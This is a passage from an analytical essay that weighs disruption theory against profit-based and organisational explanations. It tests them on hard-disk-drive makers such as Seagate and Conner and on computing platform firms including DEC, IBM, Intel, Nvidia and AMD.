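Seagate is the most detailed case in the book. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985, and its marketing staff showed them to its main customers, which made full-sized desktop computers. Those customers wanted more capacity, not a smaller drive, so Seagate lowered its sales forecasts and cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, founded by a Seagate co-founder, began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987, mostly to the computer maker Compaq, and Seagate followed a year later.

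This fits disruption theory well, because Seagate could build the drive but dropped it after its best customers showed little interest. Micropolis was the only 8-inch leader to move successfully to the next drive size, and it did so only after its chief executive had spent about 18 months forcing the company to give the new drive higher priority.

Being first did not guarantee success either. Rodime, a Scottish start-up, was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume. According to Igami, it patented the whole concept of a 3.5-inch drive in 1986 and sued its rivals, but it nearly went bankrupt in 1989 and announced in 1991 that it would stop manufacturing.

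### Did Seagate fail?

Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked these case histories in her 2014 *New Yorker* essay *The Disruption Machine*. She pointed out that in 1997, when *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out, Seagate was the largest company in the industry, with revenue of about $9 billion. Several of the start-ups that had supposedly disrupted the industry no longer existed. MiniScribe had collapsed after a fraud in which it shipped bricks in place of drives.

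Lepore also objected to how Christensen measured success. The original study counted a firm as successful if its revenue passed $50 million in any one year between 1977 and 1989, even if it later left the market. Lepore argued that the firms that succeeded in the long run were those good at steady improvement, whether or not they had been first with a new drive size.

Christensen replied to the essay in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek. He accused Lepore of dishonesty and said she had focused on his first book and ignored later work that answered her points.

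Lepore is right that Seagate didn't fail as a company, but this doesn't contradict Christensen's account of how it lost its lead in a new drive size for several years. Seagate later regained much of that business by merging with Conner in 1996. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) reports that the number of global drive makers fell from a dozen to three over the next 20 years, and Seagate was one of the three.

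In 1995, before the outcome was known, Bower and Christensen warned that established firms were ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives just as they had ignored earlier small sizes. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making the very mistake they had described. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh recount the exchange in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They note that 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives went on to dominate and that nobody makes 1.8-inch drives any more. The 1.8-inch drives did find a new market for a while in Apple's first iPods, but they never moved up from there to displace larger drives in the existing market.

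### Igami's model of the 3.5-inch drive

Seagate may also have delayed to protect its 5.25-inch sales. Igami, an economist at Yale, estimated how much of established firms' delay came from cannibalisation. He set out his method and estimates in detail in a 2013 draft, then revised the main result in the version published in 2017.

The draft uses 1,378 yearly records of individual firms. Across four changes in drive size, only about half the established firms adopted the new size, and they did so roughly two years after the entrants. Igami focuses on the move from 5.25 to 3.5 inches between 1981 and 1998, which involved 11 established firms and 14 potential entrants. Drives of both sizes went into desktop computers, so they competed directly. The other sizes mostly went into different kinds of computer.

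That choice makes the analysis cleaner, but cannibalisation was likely to matter most in the chosen transition. By contrast, an 8-inch drive for a minicomputer would have replaced few sales of 14-inch drives for mainframes, at least at first.

**Demand.** A new drive cannibalises an old one only if buyers treat them as substitutes. In the model, the market share of each type of drive follows

$$\ln\frac{s_j}{s_0} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 p_j + \alpha_2 n_j + \alpha_3 x_j + \xi_j$$

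where s_j is the share of drive type j and s_0 the share of alternatives such as removable disks. The price p_j is in thousands of dollars, n_j is 1 for a 3.5-inch drive and 0 for a 5.25-inch one, x_j is the logarithm of its capacity, and ξ_j is whatever else makes the drive popular.

Popular drives can sell for more, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Igami corrects for this by using price differences that probably come from production costs or competition, such as price changes that also appear in other regions. The correction changes α₁ from −0.93 to −3.28. With α₂ at 0.91, buyers would pay about $277 more for the smaller size, all else equal.

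This standard form of demand assumes that buyers who give up one drive switch to the others in proportion to their market shares. That is a weakness here because cannibalisation depends on the degree of substitution, which is therefore partly assumed.

**Profits.** Firms in the model choose how many drives to ship. For a firm that makes both sizes, the best number of new drives satisfies

$$p_n + \frac{\partial p_n}{\partial Q_n}\,q_n + \frac{\partial p_o}{\partial Q_n}\,q_o = c_n$$

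where n and o stand for the new and old sizes, p is the price, Q the industry's total shipments, q the firm's own shipments and c the cost of making one more drive. The third term is negative, because each extra 3.5-inch drive lowers the price that the firm gets for all its 5.25-inch drives. An entrant has no old drives to sell, so it doesn't bear this cost.

Each year, a firm that makes only old drives can leave the industry, carry on, or pay to adopt the new size. It adopts if the extra profit it expects from selling both sizes exceeds the cost of adopting. That extra profit is smaller when new drives take sales from the firm's old ones, and larger when adopting might deter a rival.

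### What adoption cost

Igami has no direct data on the cost of adoption, and instead estimates the costs that would make the firms' actual decisions most likely. The draft's main estimates are $1.99 billion for an established firm and $4.60 billion for an entrant. A small company like Rodime could never have spent billions, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two groups than for measuring what firms actually spent.

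The estimated cost of adopting the new size is 1.99 for established firms and 4.60 for entrants, which seems to count against the organisational account. But Igami cautions in the draft that the entrants' figure also includes the cost of getting into the industry. An entrant can recover an estimated 4.00 of this by leaving. If that part is the price of entry, the innovation itself cost entrants only 0.60, well below the 1.99 for established firms. Igami accepts that entrants may have been the better innovators.

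The estimates also depend on how heavily firms discount future profits, which the draft assumes instead of estimating.

| Value today of $1 next year | Established firm's cost | Entrant's cost | Recovered on leaving | Entrant's cost minus recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 cents | 2.62 | 8.69 | 12.51 | −3.82 |
| 88 cents (main estimate) | 1.99 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| 82 cents | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.01 |

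The top row is implausible because, under it, firms could make money by entering and immediately leaving. In the bottom row, the entrant's total cost is lower than the established firm's, which reverses the main finding. That row fits the firms' individual decisions somewhat better than the main estimate does, but Igami prefers 88 cents because lower values lead to too few firms adopting the new size. The draft gives no standard errors for any of these costs. The finding that established firms had a cost advantage is therefore fragile, and it is weak evidence of which group was better at engineering.

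### Switching off each motive

Igami next simulates the industry with one motive removed at a time. The draft measures the adoption gap as the percentage of entrants that have adopted by each year minus the percentage of established firms that have, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | What changes | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | Nothing | 10.32 |
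| No cannibalisation | Each established firm becomes two separate companies, one for each size | 5.27 |
| No pre-emption | Firms assume that they can't influence what rivals do | 16.45 |
| No cost difference | Both groups pay 3.30 to adopt | 51.73 |

Removing cannibalisation closes about half of the gap, reducing it by 49 percent, from 10.32 to 5.27. The draft gives the share that cannibalisation can explain as at least 51 percent, which is actually the share that remains, but the difference is too small to matter. In the published paper, Igami raises the figure to at least 57 percent.

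Without pre-emption, the gap would have been 59 percent wider. In the estimated model, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rises to 37 percent as the market is about to take off in 1988, then drops to 1 percent. By then a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and a thirteenth could expect little profit.

The last simulation has by far the largest effect, but it also changes costs drastically, raising the established firms' cost by two-thirds and cutting the entrants' by more than a quarter. With those costs, no more than two established firms ever sell both sizes at once. This result is also the least reliable of the three because it depends on the cost estimates.

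These simulations support the profit account's two main claims, that fear of cannibalisation slowed established firms down and that the wish to pre-empt rivals sped them up. But they can't show that disruption theory is wrong, because firms in the model foresee demand and production costs perfectly, so neither their customers nor their habits can lead them to overlook a promising design. Even if Seagate's managers gave up the 3.5-inch drive because their customers were unimpressed, the delay would still appear in the model as an effect of profits and costs.

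Splitting each firm in two also resembles Christensen's advice to give a disruptive product to a separate organisation, so that it wouldn't have to compete with the main business for money and engineers. If a real firm split itself this way and then moved faster, that would be evidence for both theories.

Christensen, by contrast, concluded that cannibalisation in the Seagate case was largely a result of the company's delay. Conner's drives made new kinds of computer possible, so Seagate could have sold small drives for those computers without losing many existing sales. It waited, and by 1991 it was selling its 3.5-inch drives almost entirely to its old desktop customers, often with frames that let them fit into 5.25-inch slots. These new drives replaced the old ones. Igami can't test Christensen's explanation, because the model includes only the desktop market.

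The comparison is also slightly unfair to established firms. The model includes every established firm from the start, but it counts a new company as a potential entrant only in the year it announces a product, when it is most serious about making one. A check in the draft addresses this by counting the years since the industry agreed on each new size against the entrants too. Established firms still come out as about half as likely as entrants to adopt in any given year.

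Waiting may have been reasonable. Igami calculates that a monopolist would have adopted the new size in 1986, three years after Rodime did. The established firms that did adopt it also lasted fairly well. Seven were selling both sizes at the peak and four were still selling both in 1998, while the number of entrants fell from ten to three.

### Did experience help or hurt?

If success traps firms in their old market, those with the most experience there should be the least likely to leave. King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, tested this on 174 organisations, nearly every company that made hard drives between 1976 and 1995. They measured experience by how many drives of earlier sizes a firm had sold, giving more weight to recent years.

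More experienced disk-drive makers were more likely to enter new markets, not less. A firm with one standard deviation more experience than another had about 86 percent higher odds of entering the next market in a given year. Having made such a move before did not raise the odds, so firms don't seem to have become better at changing through practice. Japanese firms had nearly eight times the odds of American ones, even after allowing for experience and size.

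King and Tucci also estimated what each firm would have sold if it had made the other choice. A typical established firm that moved into 5.25-inch drives could expect to sell about 87,000 drives, compared with 6,000 if it had stayed out. A typical established firm that stayed out could expect to sell 3,000, compared with about 18,000 if it had moved. The firms with the most to gain were the most likely to move, which suggests that managers generally judged their own prospects well.

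The estimates don't show that every firm should have moved, because they measure units sold, not profit, and leave out the cost of entering. Each firm would also have sold less if all of them had entered at once.

This result is compatible with Igami's because King and Tucci compare established firms with one another, while Igami compares them with entrants. An experienced drive maker could move faster than an inexperienced one and still be slower than a start-up with no other products.

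The conflict with Christensen is also smaller than it looks. He was mainly interested in the few firms at the top, and King and Tucci say their methods can't explain why a particular market leader loses its place. They found no significant evidence that the five leading firms in each drive size were slower to enter the next, but with so few firms, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

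The two sides also disagree about who survived. *The Innovator's Dilemma* says that every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry. It notes that this applies best to independent makers, and that computer companies such as IBM survived by making drives for their own machines. King and Tucci found that eight of the ten largest drive makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size, five of them with 14-inch drives. They consider Conner, one of the other two, an entrant in name only, because Compaq had financed it and for several years bought 70 percent of its output.

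Conner's success therefore owed much to a large customer that wanted the new product and was willing to pay for its development. Disruption theory also gives large customers a central role, but usually to explain why an established firm stays with its existing products.

### The 77 cases

King and Baatartogtokh looked beyond disk drives. They collected 77 examples of disruption from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and asked one or more experts on each case whether it met four conditions of the theory. They did not mention disruption until the end of each interview.

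| Condition | Cases that met it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what most customers could use | 17 (22%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The seven included Amazon and the software company Salesforce. One case that failed the first condition was local butchers. Large meatpacking companies supposedly disrupted them in the 1880s, but the butchers had used the same tools and methods for decades.

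Requiring four conditions at once does not fully explain the low total. If every case had met all four, and the experts had a one in five chance of misjudging each condition, about 32 of the 77 cases would still have passed. King and Baatartogtokh also counted a condition as met when experts on the same case disagreed, which favoured the theory.

Sixty cases failed the second condition, which required experts to say whether products had improved faster than "most customers could absorb". This test is reasonable for low-end disruption but too strict for new-market disruption, where the first buyers previously had no such product, so some of the 60 could still fit the theory.

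Even so, the experts' answers about computing fit Christensen's theory poorly. King and Baatartogtokh had expected many examples of oversupply there, because chips improved so quickly, but the experts saw few. Firms often found uses for the extra power, as Apple did when it gave the first Macintosh a fast processor to run an interface that beginners could understand.

In 2006, Christensen replied to earlier statistical critics that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case studies supported him. The survey was partly meant to address that argument, but a yes-or-no question is still a blunt measure. Its experts judged events long after the outcome, and because they were anonymous, other researchers can't check their credentials or ask them to explain an answer. "Floundered" could mean losing a significant share of the market, which covers a wide range of outcomes. King co-wrote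 both this survey and the study of experience in disk drives, so the two are not entirely independent criticisms.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article also suggests that entrants often win simply because they outnumber established firms. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity attracted a rush of firms, most of them new. In disk drives, if the 17 firms of 1976 and the 129 later entrants had all been equally likely to lead the next drive size, the leader would have been an entrant 88 percent of the time, even if established firms made no mistakes. The real odds in each transition were different because the firms were not all in business at once, but a list of winners is still poor evidence that established firms made mistakes.

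### Which explanations survive

There is strong evidence that established disk-drive makers were slow to adopt new drive sizes. Christensen and Igami both found that about half or fewer of them adopted a new size, and that those that did were about two years late. The evidence that they failed in large numbers is much weaker. Many entrants failed too, experienced firms tended to move to new sizes and do well, and Seagate outlived the company that had overtaken it. Disruption theory holds up as a warning about how a firm can drop a good project, but not as a forecast that leading firms will lose their markets.

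Disruption theory and the profit account probably apply to different transitions. Makers of 14-inch drives had few sales to lose to 8-inch drives at first, because those drives sold to a separate group of buyers, minicomputer makers. Christensen's explanation therefore fits the 14-inch makers' lack of interest better. Makers of 5.25-inch drives had more to lose once 3.5-inch drives were good enough for ordinary desktop computers. Cannibalisation convincingly explains delay after that point, but it is a less convincing explanation of Seagate's decision in 1985, when its customers did not yet want the 3.5-inch drive.

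The organisational account gets the least support. Seagate had working prototypes two years before Conner shipped anything, and experience with old drives helped firms to sell new ones. A narrower version could still be true. After building a prototype for each new size, firms had to find the right arrangement of parts through long trial and error, set up new assembly lines, and produce reliably in volume. Igami's estimates don't rule out that entrants did this work more cheaply.

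## Did platform firms in computing fail in the same way?

A computer maker could replace one company's disk drives with another's fairly easily, so Seagate could do little to keep its customers once Conner offered drives they preferred. A platform firm has more protection because other companies design their software and equipment to work with its product, and a customer who leaves has to replace much of that as well.

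Suppose it costs a software company $200,000 to adapt a program to a new computer, and the company earns $50 on each copy. It must sell 4,000 copies to break even. If one owner in 20 buys the program, the company will ignore any computer with fewer than 80,000 owners. A computer with few owners therefore gets little software, which makes it hard to attract more owners. This protects a firm with a leading platform from better designs, but it can hurt that firm when it enters a market where another company's platform is already popular.

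### Digital Equipment's three personal computers

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) led the market for minicomputers, which laboratories and factories bought when a mainframe was too big or too expensive. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, DEC failed to see the damage that personal computers would do to its main business. But it probably had more warning than that suggests. Xconomy's *The Ongoing Story of the Route 128 Minicomputer Industry* (2008) recounts that Gordon Bell, DEC's chief architect for many years, identified the pressure from microprocessors long before the company declined.

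DEC also built personal computers. It announced three, priced from $3,500 to $5,000, on 10 May 1982, nine months after IBM announced its own. *DEC Adds 3 Personal Computers* (Pollack, 1982) reported that analysts found the machines technically impressive and aggressively priced, but said DEC had little experience selling to offices. DEC's president, Ken Olsen, called them the company's most exciting and significant products to date, according to *DEC Introduces Personal Computers* (Seltzer, 1982), an article for the company newspaper.

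DEC's problem was that it had built three different platforms. A company timeline from Digital (1997) shows that the Professional was based on DEC's PDP-11 minicomputer and the DECmate II on its PDP-8 minicomputer. The Rainbow used an Intel processor. Olsen himself had started the Rainbow project in 1981 to compete directly with IBM, according to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026). Its designers reused the Professional's case, keyboard and monitor but gave it a different circuit board.

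The Rainbow could run MS-DOS, the operating system that Microsoft supplied for the IBM PC, but its hardware was largely incompatible with IBM's, as Edwards (2010), in *[ Retro Scan of the Week ] The DEC Rainbow 100*, points out. Many popular programs controlled IBM's hardware directly to gain speed, so they would not work on a Rainbow. If DEC had sold 120,000 computers, split evenly among its three lines, each line would have had 40,000 owners, too few for the software company in the example, while a single line with all 120,000 would have had enough.

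DEC planned to sell all three computers through shops, distributors, its own business centres and its sales force. Creative Computing (1984) reported that DEC dropped this plan a few months later because it was struggling to explain how the products differed. DEC then assigned them to different outlets, with the DECmate going to its own centres and the Rainbow to independent retailers.

DEC's president started one of these projects and promoted all three, whereas disruption theory implies that the company would have underfunded and neglected them. Fear of cannibalisation would explain high prices or a late launch better than it explains three machines that couldn't share software. The organisational account fits best, because DEC was used to designing its own processors and operating systems for technically skilled customers, and two of its three PCs followed that practice while the market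 was settling on one standard.

Bell also blames Olsen's management, writing that Olsen loved having many options but disliked killing projects. For example, Bell says Olsen continued a project to build a large computer from ECL, a fast but power-hungry type of circuit, against the data and the advice of DEC's engineers. DEC launched its ECL machine, the VAX 9000, in 1989, and it sold badly. This later episode is closer to disruption theory, since DEC was moving up towards mainframes while cheap microprocessors were catching up with its minicomputers. Compaq, known for its IBM-compatible PCs, bought DEC in 1998.

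### IBM's separate PC unit

IBM knew how its own procedures could spoil a product. In the late 1970s it responded to DEC's minicomputers with the 4300, which kept some mainframe technology because the mainframe division insisted on it. The designers gave up full compatibility with IBM's mainframes to make room for technical improvements, and the 4300 cost more than DEC's machines. Most customers rejected these compromises, according to *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012). Rebecca Henderson also worked on the aligner research.

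When companies began buying personal computers, IBM let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, work under different rules. The group reported directly to the chief executive and had less than a year to produce a computer. Some observers thought IBM's normal methods would have taken two or three years just to reach the necessary decisions. Any senior manager could still object, but had to travel to headquarters immediately, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection, and nobody objected during the following year.

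The Boca Raton group bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, then a company of 32 people. It published technical details so that other firms could make compatible software and equipment, and it sold the computer through Sears and ComputerLand. Officially, it forecast sales of just over 200,000, a figure it kept low to avoid alarming senior managers. The first models eventually sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

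IBM's name had helped its PC win corporate customers, but sharing a reputation caused conflict between divisions. Mainframe customers paid for reliability, while PC makers had to release products quickly and accept some failures. In 1983 IBM launched the PCjr, a home computer whose keyboard was ridiculed, and had to write off much of its stock. Later, the PC division's only hard drive supplier delivered faulty drives. As PCs spread among mainframe customers, other divisions complained that such failures were damaging the company's reputation. IBM's sales force also resented competing with retailers for the same buyers, because it earned no commission on sales through shops.

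Bresnahan and colleagues call a reputation like this a necessarily shared asset, because no reorganisation can separate it between two related businesses under one owner. Suppose mainframe buyers want IBM to test products for 24 months before selling them, while the PC market rewards a delay of only 4. Each business loses money in proportion to the square of the gap between the actual delay and its ideal one. If customers judge both businesses by a single reputation, IBM has to choose one delay, t, for both. Its total loss in millions of dollars might be

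$$L(t) = 3(24-t)^2 + (t-4)^2$$

where mainframes have three times the weight because they bring in more profit. The loss is smallest at 19 months, when mainframes lose $75 million and PCs lose $225 million. IBM has made the best choice available to it, and its PCs still take almost five times as long to test as an independent rival's. Selling the PC business would remove the conflict, but the business would lose the help of IBM's name.

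IBM brought the unit back under control in stages. The division lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983, and in January 1985 another division took over all its sales to retailers. From then on, its products went through the usual internal consultation. Compaq, not IBM, introduced the first PC with Intel's 80386 processor. IBM then tried to move the industry to a proprietary design in its PS/2 computers. The design would help PCs work with large systems, which few PC buyers needed yet. In 1988 a group of rival manufacturers announced their own standard, which, unlike IBM's new design, worked with existing expansion cards.

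Cannibalisation explains little of this. In the early 1980s PCs were not replacing mainframes, and IBM's mainframe business faced no serious competition from smaller machines until about a decade after IBM decided to enter the PC market. Bresnahan and colleagues find that even then the threat came more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs. Disruption theory explains somewhat more, because IBM eventually ran the PC business to suit its mainframe business. But IBM had already set up a separate organisation, as Christensen recommends, and the conflict arose after that organisation had succeeded.

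The organisational account fits best if it includes conflicts between divisions that understand their markets well. In a comment published with *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, the economist Giovanni Dosi points to how well IBM's proprietary standards, central coordination, good after-sales service and other traits fitted together. Those traits would have been hard to change one at a time. Bresnahan and colleagues also mention an older explanation, that IBM's managers wrongly applied ideas from mainframes to PCs. IBM's top committee left few records, so historians can't tell whether it took back control after a careful calculation or a political fight.

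It is also uncertain how long an independent IBM unit would have stayed ahead. The unit had developed its first PC quickly by using parts anyone could buy, which also made the computer easy for rivals to copy. Independence would have helped it respond faster, but it would still have faced competitors that accepted low margins.

Microsoft later had a similar conflict. In the 1990s it created a separate group for its web browser. The group grew to more than 4,000 people, and Microsoft won the largest share of the browser market. But a browser that worked equally well on every kind of computer could have weakened Windows. Microsoft eventually put the Windows business in charge, and the company had little part in the growth of internet search, online shopping or social networks.

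### How Intel absorbed RISC

An instruction set is the list of basic operations that a processor can carry out, and software prepared for one set won't normally run on another. IBM's choice of an Intel processor made Intel's set, known as x86, the standard for PCs. In the early 1980s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built processors with fewer, simpler instructions. This approach is called RISC, for reduced instruction set computer. The time a program takes is

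$$\text{time} = \text{instructions} \times \frac{\text{cycles}}{\text{instruction}} \times \frac{\text{time}}{\text{cycle}}$$

DEC engineers later compared RISC with the complex instruction set of the company's own VAX minicomputers. The VAX needed about 75 percent as many instructions for the same program, but each instruction took five or six times as many cycles. RISC was therefore about four times as fast when the cycles were equally long.

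DEC was slow to act on this advantage. Dileep Bhandarkar, who had worked there, told the computer-architecture conference ISCA (2013) that DEC cancelled its RISC project, PRISM, in 1988. Rivals' RISC machines were gaining sales, so DEC adopted processors from MIPS in 1989 and introduced its own Alpha design in 1992. Each change meant moving VAX software to a new instruction set.

Intel and its smaller rival AMD found a way to avoid such a move. Their processors accepted the old x86 instructions, translated them into simpler ones inside the chip, and ran those with the methods RISC designers were using. Customers could keep their software and still get most of the speed of a RISC chip.

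This was difficult engineering, and the companies put design teams of about 500 people on it. If 500 engineers cost $200,000 each a year and work for four years, the design costs $400 million. That adds $4 to the price of each chip if the company sells 100 million, but $800 if it sells 500,000. Intel sold enough PC processors to pay for such work, while RISC manufacturers split a smaller market among incompatible instruction sets. By 2000, x86 processors dominated both desktop computers and small servers.

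RISC was probably the better design, and Intel did not ignore it, yet the established platform kept most PC and server sales. That supports the case for letting others experiment and then copying what works. The translation still used power and chip space, though. This mattered little in desktops but much more in phones, where RISC processors based on ARM's designs became standard.

### Itanium, the radical design that Intel chose

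Before Intel adopted ideas from RISC, it had tried to establish a more ambitious instruction set than x86. In the 1970s its co-founder Gordon Moore hired a team to design an instruction set that he hoped would last as long as the company. The project ran years late, so Intel gave another team 52 weeks to make a stopgap, the 8086. They designed its instruction set in about three weeks, and IBM used a version of the 8086 in its PC. Intel announced the first team's processor, the iAPX 432, in 1981, but it performed badly and Intel dropped it in 1986.

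In the 1990s Intel joined Hewlett-Packard to develop another replacement, Itanium, for computers that handled data in units of 64 bits instead of 32. Each wide instruction could contain several operations that ran at the same time. The compiler had to find operations that didn't depend on one another, and giving it this job was meant to let engineers simplify the hardware. If an instruction has room for six operations but the compiler finds only two on average, the chip runs at a third of its top speed.

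Itanium worked well for scientific programs with regular calculations but much worse for ordinary programs, because a compiler can't easily predict which branch a program will follow or how long a memory request will take. It also arrived late. In 2003 AMD began selling processors that extended x86 to 64 bits and still ran existing 32-bit software. Intel adopted a compatible extension the following year, and 64-bit x86 became standard in PCs and servers.

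Intel may have had a profit motive for backing Itanium, though it was not protecting an old design. AMD, its main rival, had the right to make x86 processors and could have been left behind if the industry had moved to Itanium. Itanium's failure supports the view that most unconventional designs deserve caution, even when the market leader backs them. It is weaker evidence about inference chips that depend on a compiler in the same way, because AI models consist largely of the regular calculations that suited Itanium.

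### The price of an iPhone processor

Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive from 2005 to 2013, turned down a chance to supply the processor for the first iPhone. In a 2013 *Atlantic* interview with Alexis Madrigal, reproduced in MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel*, he said that Apple had offered a fixed price below Intel's forecast cost for the chip, and that higher sales couldn't have made up the difference. He later concluded that the cost forecast was wrong and that sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected.

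Intel overestimated the cost of each chip and underestimated how many it would sell, and either error alone would have made refusal look sensible. Some invented figures show why. Suppose Apple offers $10 a chip, Intel expects each to cost $12 to make, and development costs $100 million. Intel would refuse at any volume, because each sale would add to its loss. If the true cost is $8, Intel would earn $20 million before development costs on sales of 10 million chips, and would still lose money overall. On sales of a billion, it would earn $2 billion before development costs.

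Intel already made processors suitable for phones. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel*, infers that Apple wanted a chip from Intel's XScale line, which used ARM's instruction set, because no x86 processor could have fitted in an iPhone. In June 2006, Intel agreed to sell the business that made these processors, which were used in a BlackBerry, Palm's Treo and Motorola's Q, to Marvell for $600 million (Intel, 2006). The sale closed in November (Marvell, 2006), two months before Apple unveiled the iPhone.

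The sale fits the profit account poorly, because phone chips were not yet taking sales from Intel's PC processors. Disruption theory explains more of it, because an Intel processor could sell for $100, while one based on ARM's designs might sell for $10 and often for less than a dollar. Intel said that the sale would let it concentrate on its core businesses, including low-power x86 processors. But Apple, an important customer that had recently chosen Intel's chips for its Mac computers, was asking for the new product, which doesn't fit the theory well. Intel's costs and expected margins seem to have mattered more than any lack of customer interest.

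Otellini also saw the trend towards cheap devices. In 2005 he drew a chart for Intel's managers showing that the industry was heading for a billion devices a year at $100 each, which would require processors that Intel could sell for $10. He told Madrigal that it took until about 2011 for everyone at Intel to understand this. The organisational account may therefore explain some of the delay, although it is hard to separate a failure to understand cheap chips from a reluctance to earn so little on them.

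Opinion at the time was kinder to Intel than later histories, as the title of the 2006 news report *Intel's mobile chip sell-off seen prudent* shows. Intel had already lost money in this market. It had paid $1.6 billion for DSPC, whose business was part of the sale, as Globes' *Intel sells DSPC for $600m 7 years after paying $1.6b* notes. Intel also remained very profitable without phones, earning $11 billion in 2012, more than Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell combined.

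### Larrabee and CUDA

Intel tried to enter the graphics market, which Nvidia and AMD led. It started the Larrabee project in 2005, according to IEEE Computer Society, and planned to sell a graphics card built from many small x86 cores. These would be easier to program for non-graphics work than the specialised circuits in most graphics chips. Intel hoped its software advantage would carry over to graphics.

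In December 2009 Intel cancelled its Larrabee graphics card because the chip and its software were behind schedule and would no longer be competitive, according to Reuters' *Intel Bails on Larrabee Graphics Chip*. A month earlier, Intel's chief technology officer had demonstrated Larrabee running at a trillion calculations a second, and the company had been saying that the project was on schedule, according to *Intel Shelves Larrabee as a GPU Project*. Intel later said it would use ideas from Larrabee in a line of server products, in a statement quoted in AnandTech's *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU*.

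Nvidia pursued the same opportunity by paying for software and extra circuitry before many customers wanted either. Before it introduced CUDA in 2006, scientists who used graphics chips for calculations had to write their calculations as drawing instructions. Nvidia supported CUDA on the cards it sold to gamers, most of whom had no use for it.

That spending looks far-sighted now that neural networks run on GPUs. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, on two Nvidia gaming cards. But an observer that year could reasonably have called CUDA an expensive service for a small group of scientists, since Nvidia's profit was only $560 million, about a twentieth of Intel's.

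Sales to gamers also limited Nvidia's risk. If scientific computing had never grown, Nvidia would have lost what it spent on CUDA but would still have had a graphics business. Intel needed Larrabee to compete in graphics before it could build a similar base of users.

Intel worked on Larrabee for about four years, which counts against the idea that it simply had too little incentive to enter new markets. The failure loosely fits the organisational account, because Intel's experience with a few powerful cores may have been a poor guide to graphics, where many small processors have to work together. But Intel said publicly only that the project was late, and a delay can have many causes. Intel later bought AI-chip start-ups, and their fate is a better test of whether it could acquire skills it had failed to develop.

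### Did AMD make Intel innovate more?

In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) tested whether a platform firm innovates less without a close rival. They studied PC processors from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD together had about 95 percent of sales. In their model, the firms set prices and research spending, and buyers decide each quarter whether to upgrade. They fitted the model to actual prices, market shares and improvements in speed, then simulated a market in which AMD had never existed.

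| Result of the simulation | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Index of innovation in the industry's best chip | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| Industry research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Benefit to consumers | – | $12 billion a year lower |

Without AMD, research spending would have doubled, but innovation would have been only 4.2 percent faster and prices would have been 50 percent higher. Consumers would have been worse off, because faster chips would not have made up for the higher prices.

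This seems to contradict Arrow's result that a secure monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm. In Arrow's model, the monopolist keeps earning its old profit if it does nothing. But processors last for years, so a monopolist that stops improving them soon runs out of customers. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases replaced an older computer, so Intel was competing with the chips it had already sold.

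Suppose a user owns a chip with a performance of 100 and would pay $2 for each additional point. Intel can charge this user up to $20 for a chip rated 110 and up to $100 for one rated 150, which gives it a strong reason to make a big improvement. If AMD offers a chip rated 140 for $30, the user gains $50 from buying it. Intel has to match that gain to win the sale, so it can charge at most $50 for its chip rated 150, half of what it could charge without competition.

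The result depends on conditions in the industry. Goettler and Gordon find that competition would have increased innovation if enough first-time buyers had been entering the market, because a monopolist would then have depended less on upgrades. In their model, competition also increases innovation if buyers care much more about quality and less about price, or if a firm that falls behind can copy some of the leader's advances, but fewer than AMD apparently could.

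AI chips may be closer to the case in which competition helps. When data centres are expanding quickly, many of the GPUs they buy add capacity instead of replacing old chips, so Nvidia can sell many GPUs to customers who have no reason to discard the ones they own. The estimate for Intel shouldn't be used to argue that Nvidia would innovate faster without rivals.

Goettler and Gordon also measure innovation by speed alone. Their model does not cover whether Intel would have developed a good phone processor, and it does not separately count AMD's extension of x86 to 64 bits. Without AMD, Intel could have continued with Itanium for longer. A leading firm can make its existing products faster every year and still pass over a different kind of product that customers would have wanted.

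### The successes that few people study

Historians have much more reason to write about IBM losing the PC market or Intel refusing to make the iPhone's processor than about Intel building the maths coprocessor, once a separate chip, into its main processor. Yet this is a case where Intel took over a specialist product, and customers got a better processor.

IBM had many such successes. In 1964 it announced the System/360, a single compatible family that replaced its four incompatible lines of computers. The managers of all the existing lines opposed the change, but the new family earned more revenue than any other computer line for over two decades. IBM also kept adding other people's inventions to its mainframes, including technologies for airline reservations and cash machines.

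Published cases can overstate how often platform firms failed. If firms handled 90 of 100 promising outside ideas well, but historians wrote about eight of the ten failures and only four of the successes, two-thirds of the published cases would be failures. Nobody has a complete list for computing like the DISK/TREND Reports for disk drives, so the true failure rate is unknown.

Bresnahan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a firm was badly managed because it lost. They consider IBM extremely well managed when it entered the PC market. The table can help compare the explanations, but it covers only well-known cases, so it can't show how often platform firms fail.

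| Case | What the firm knew | What it did | What happened | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
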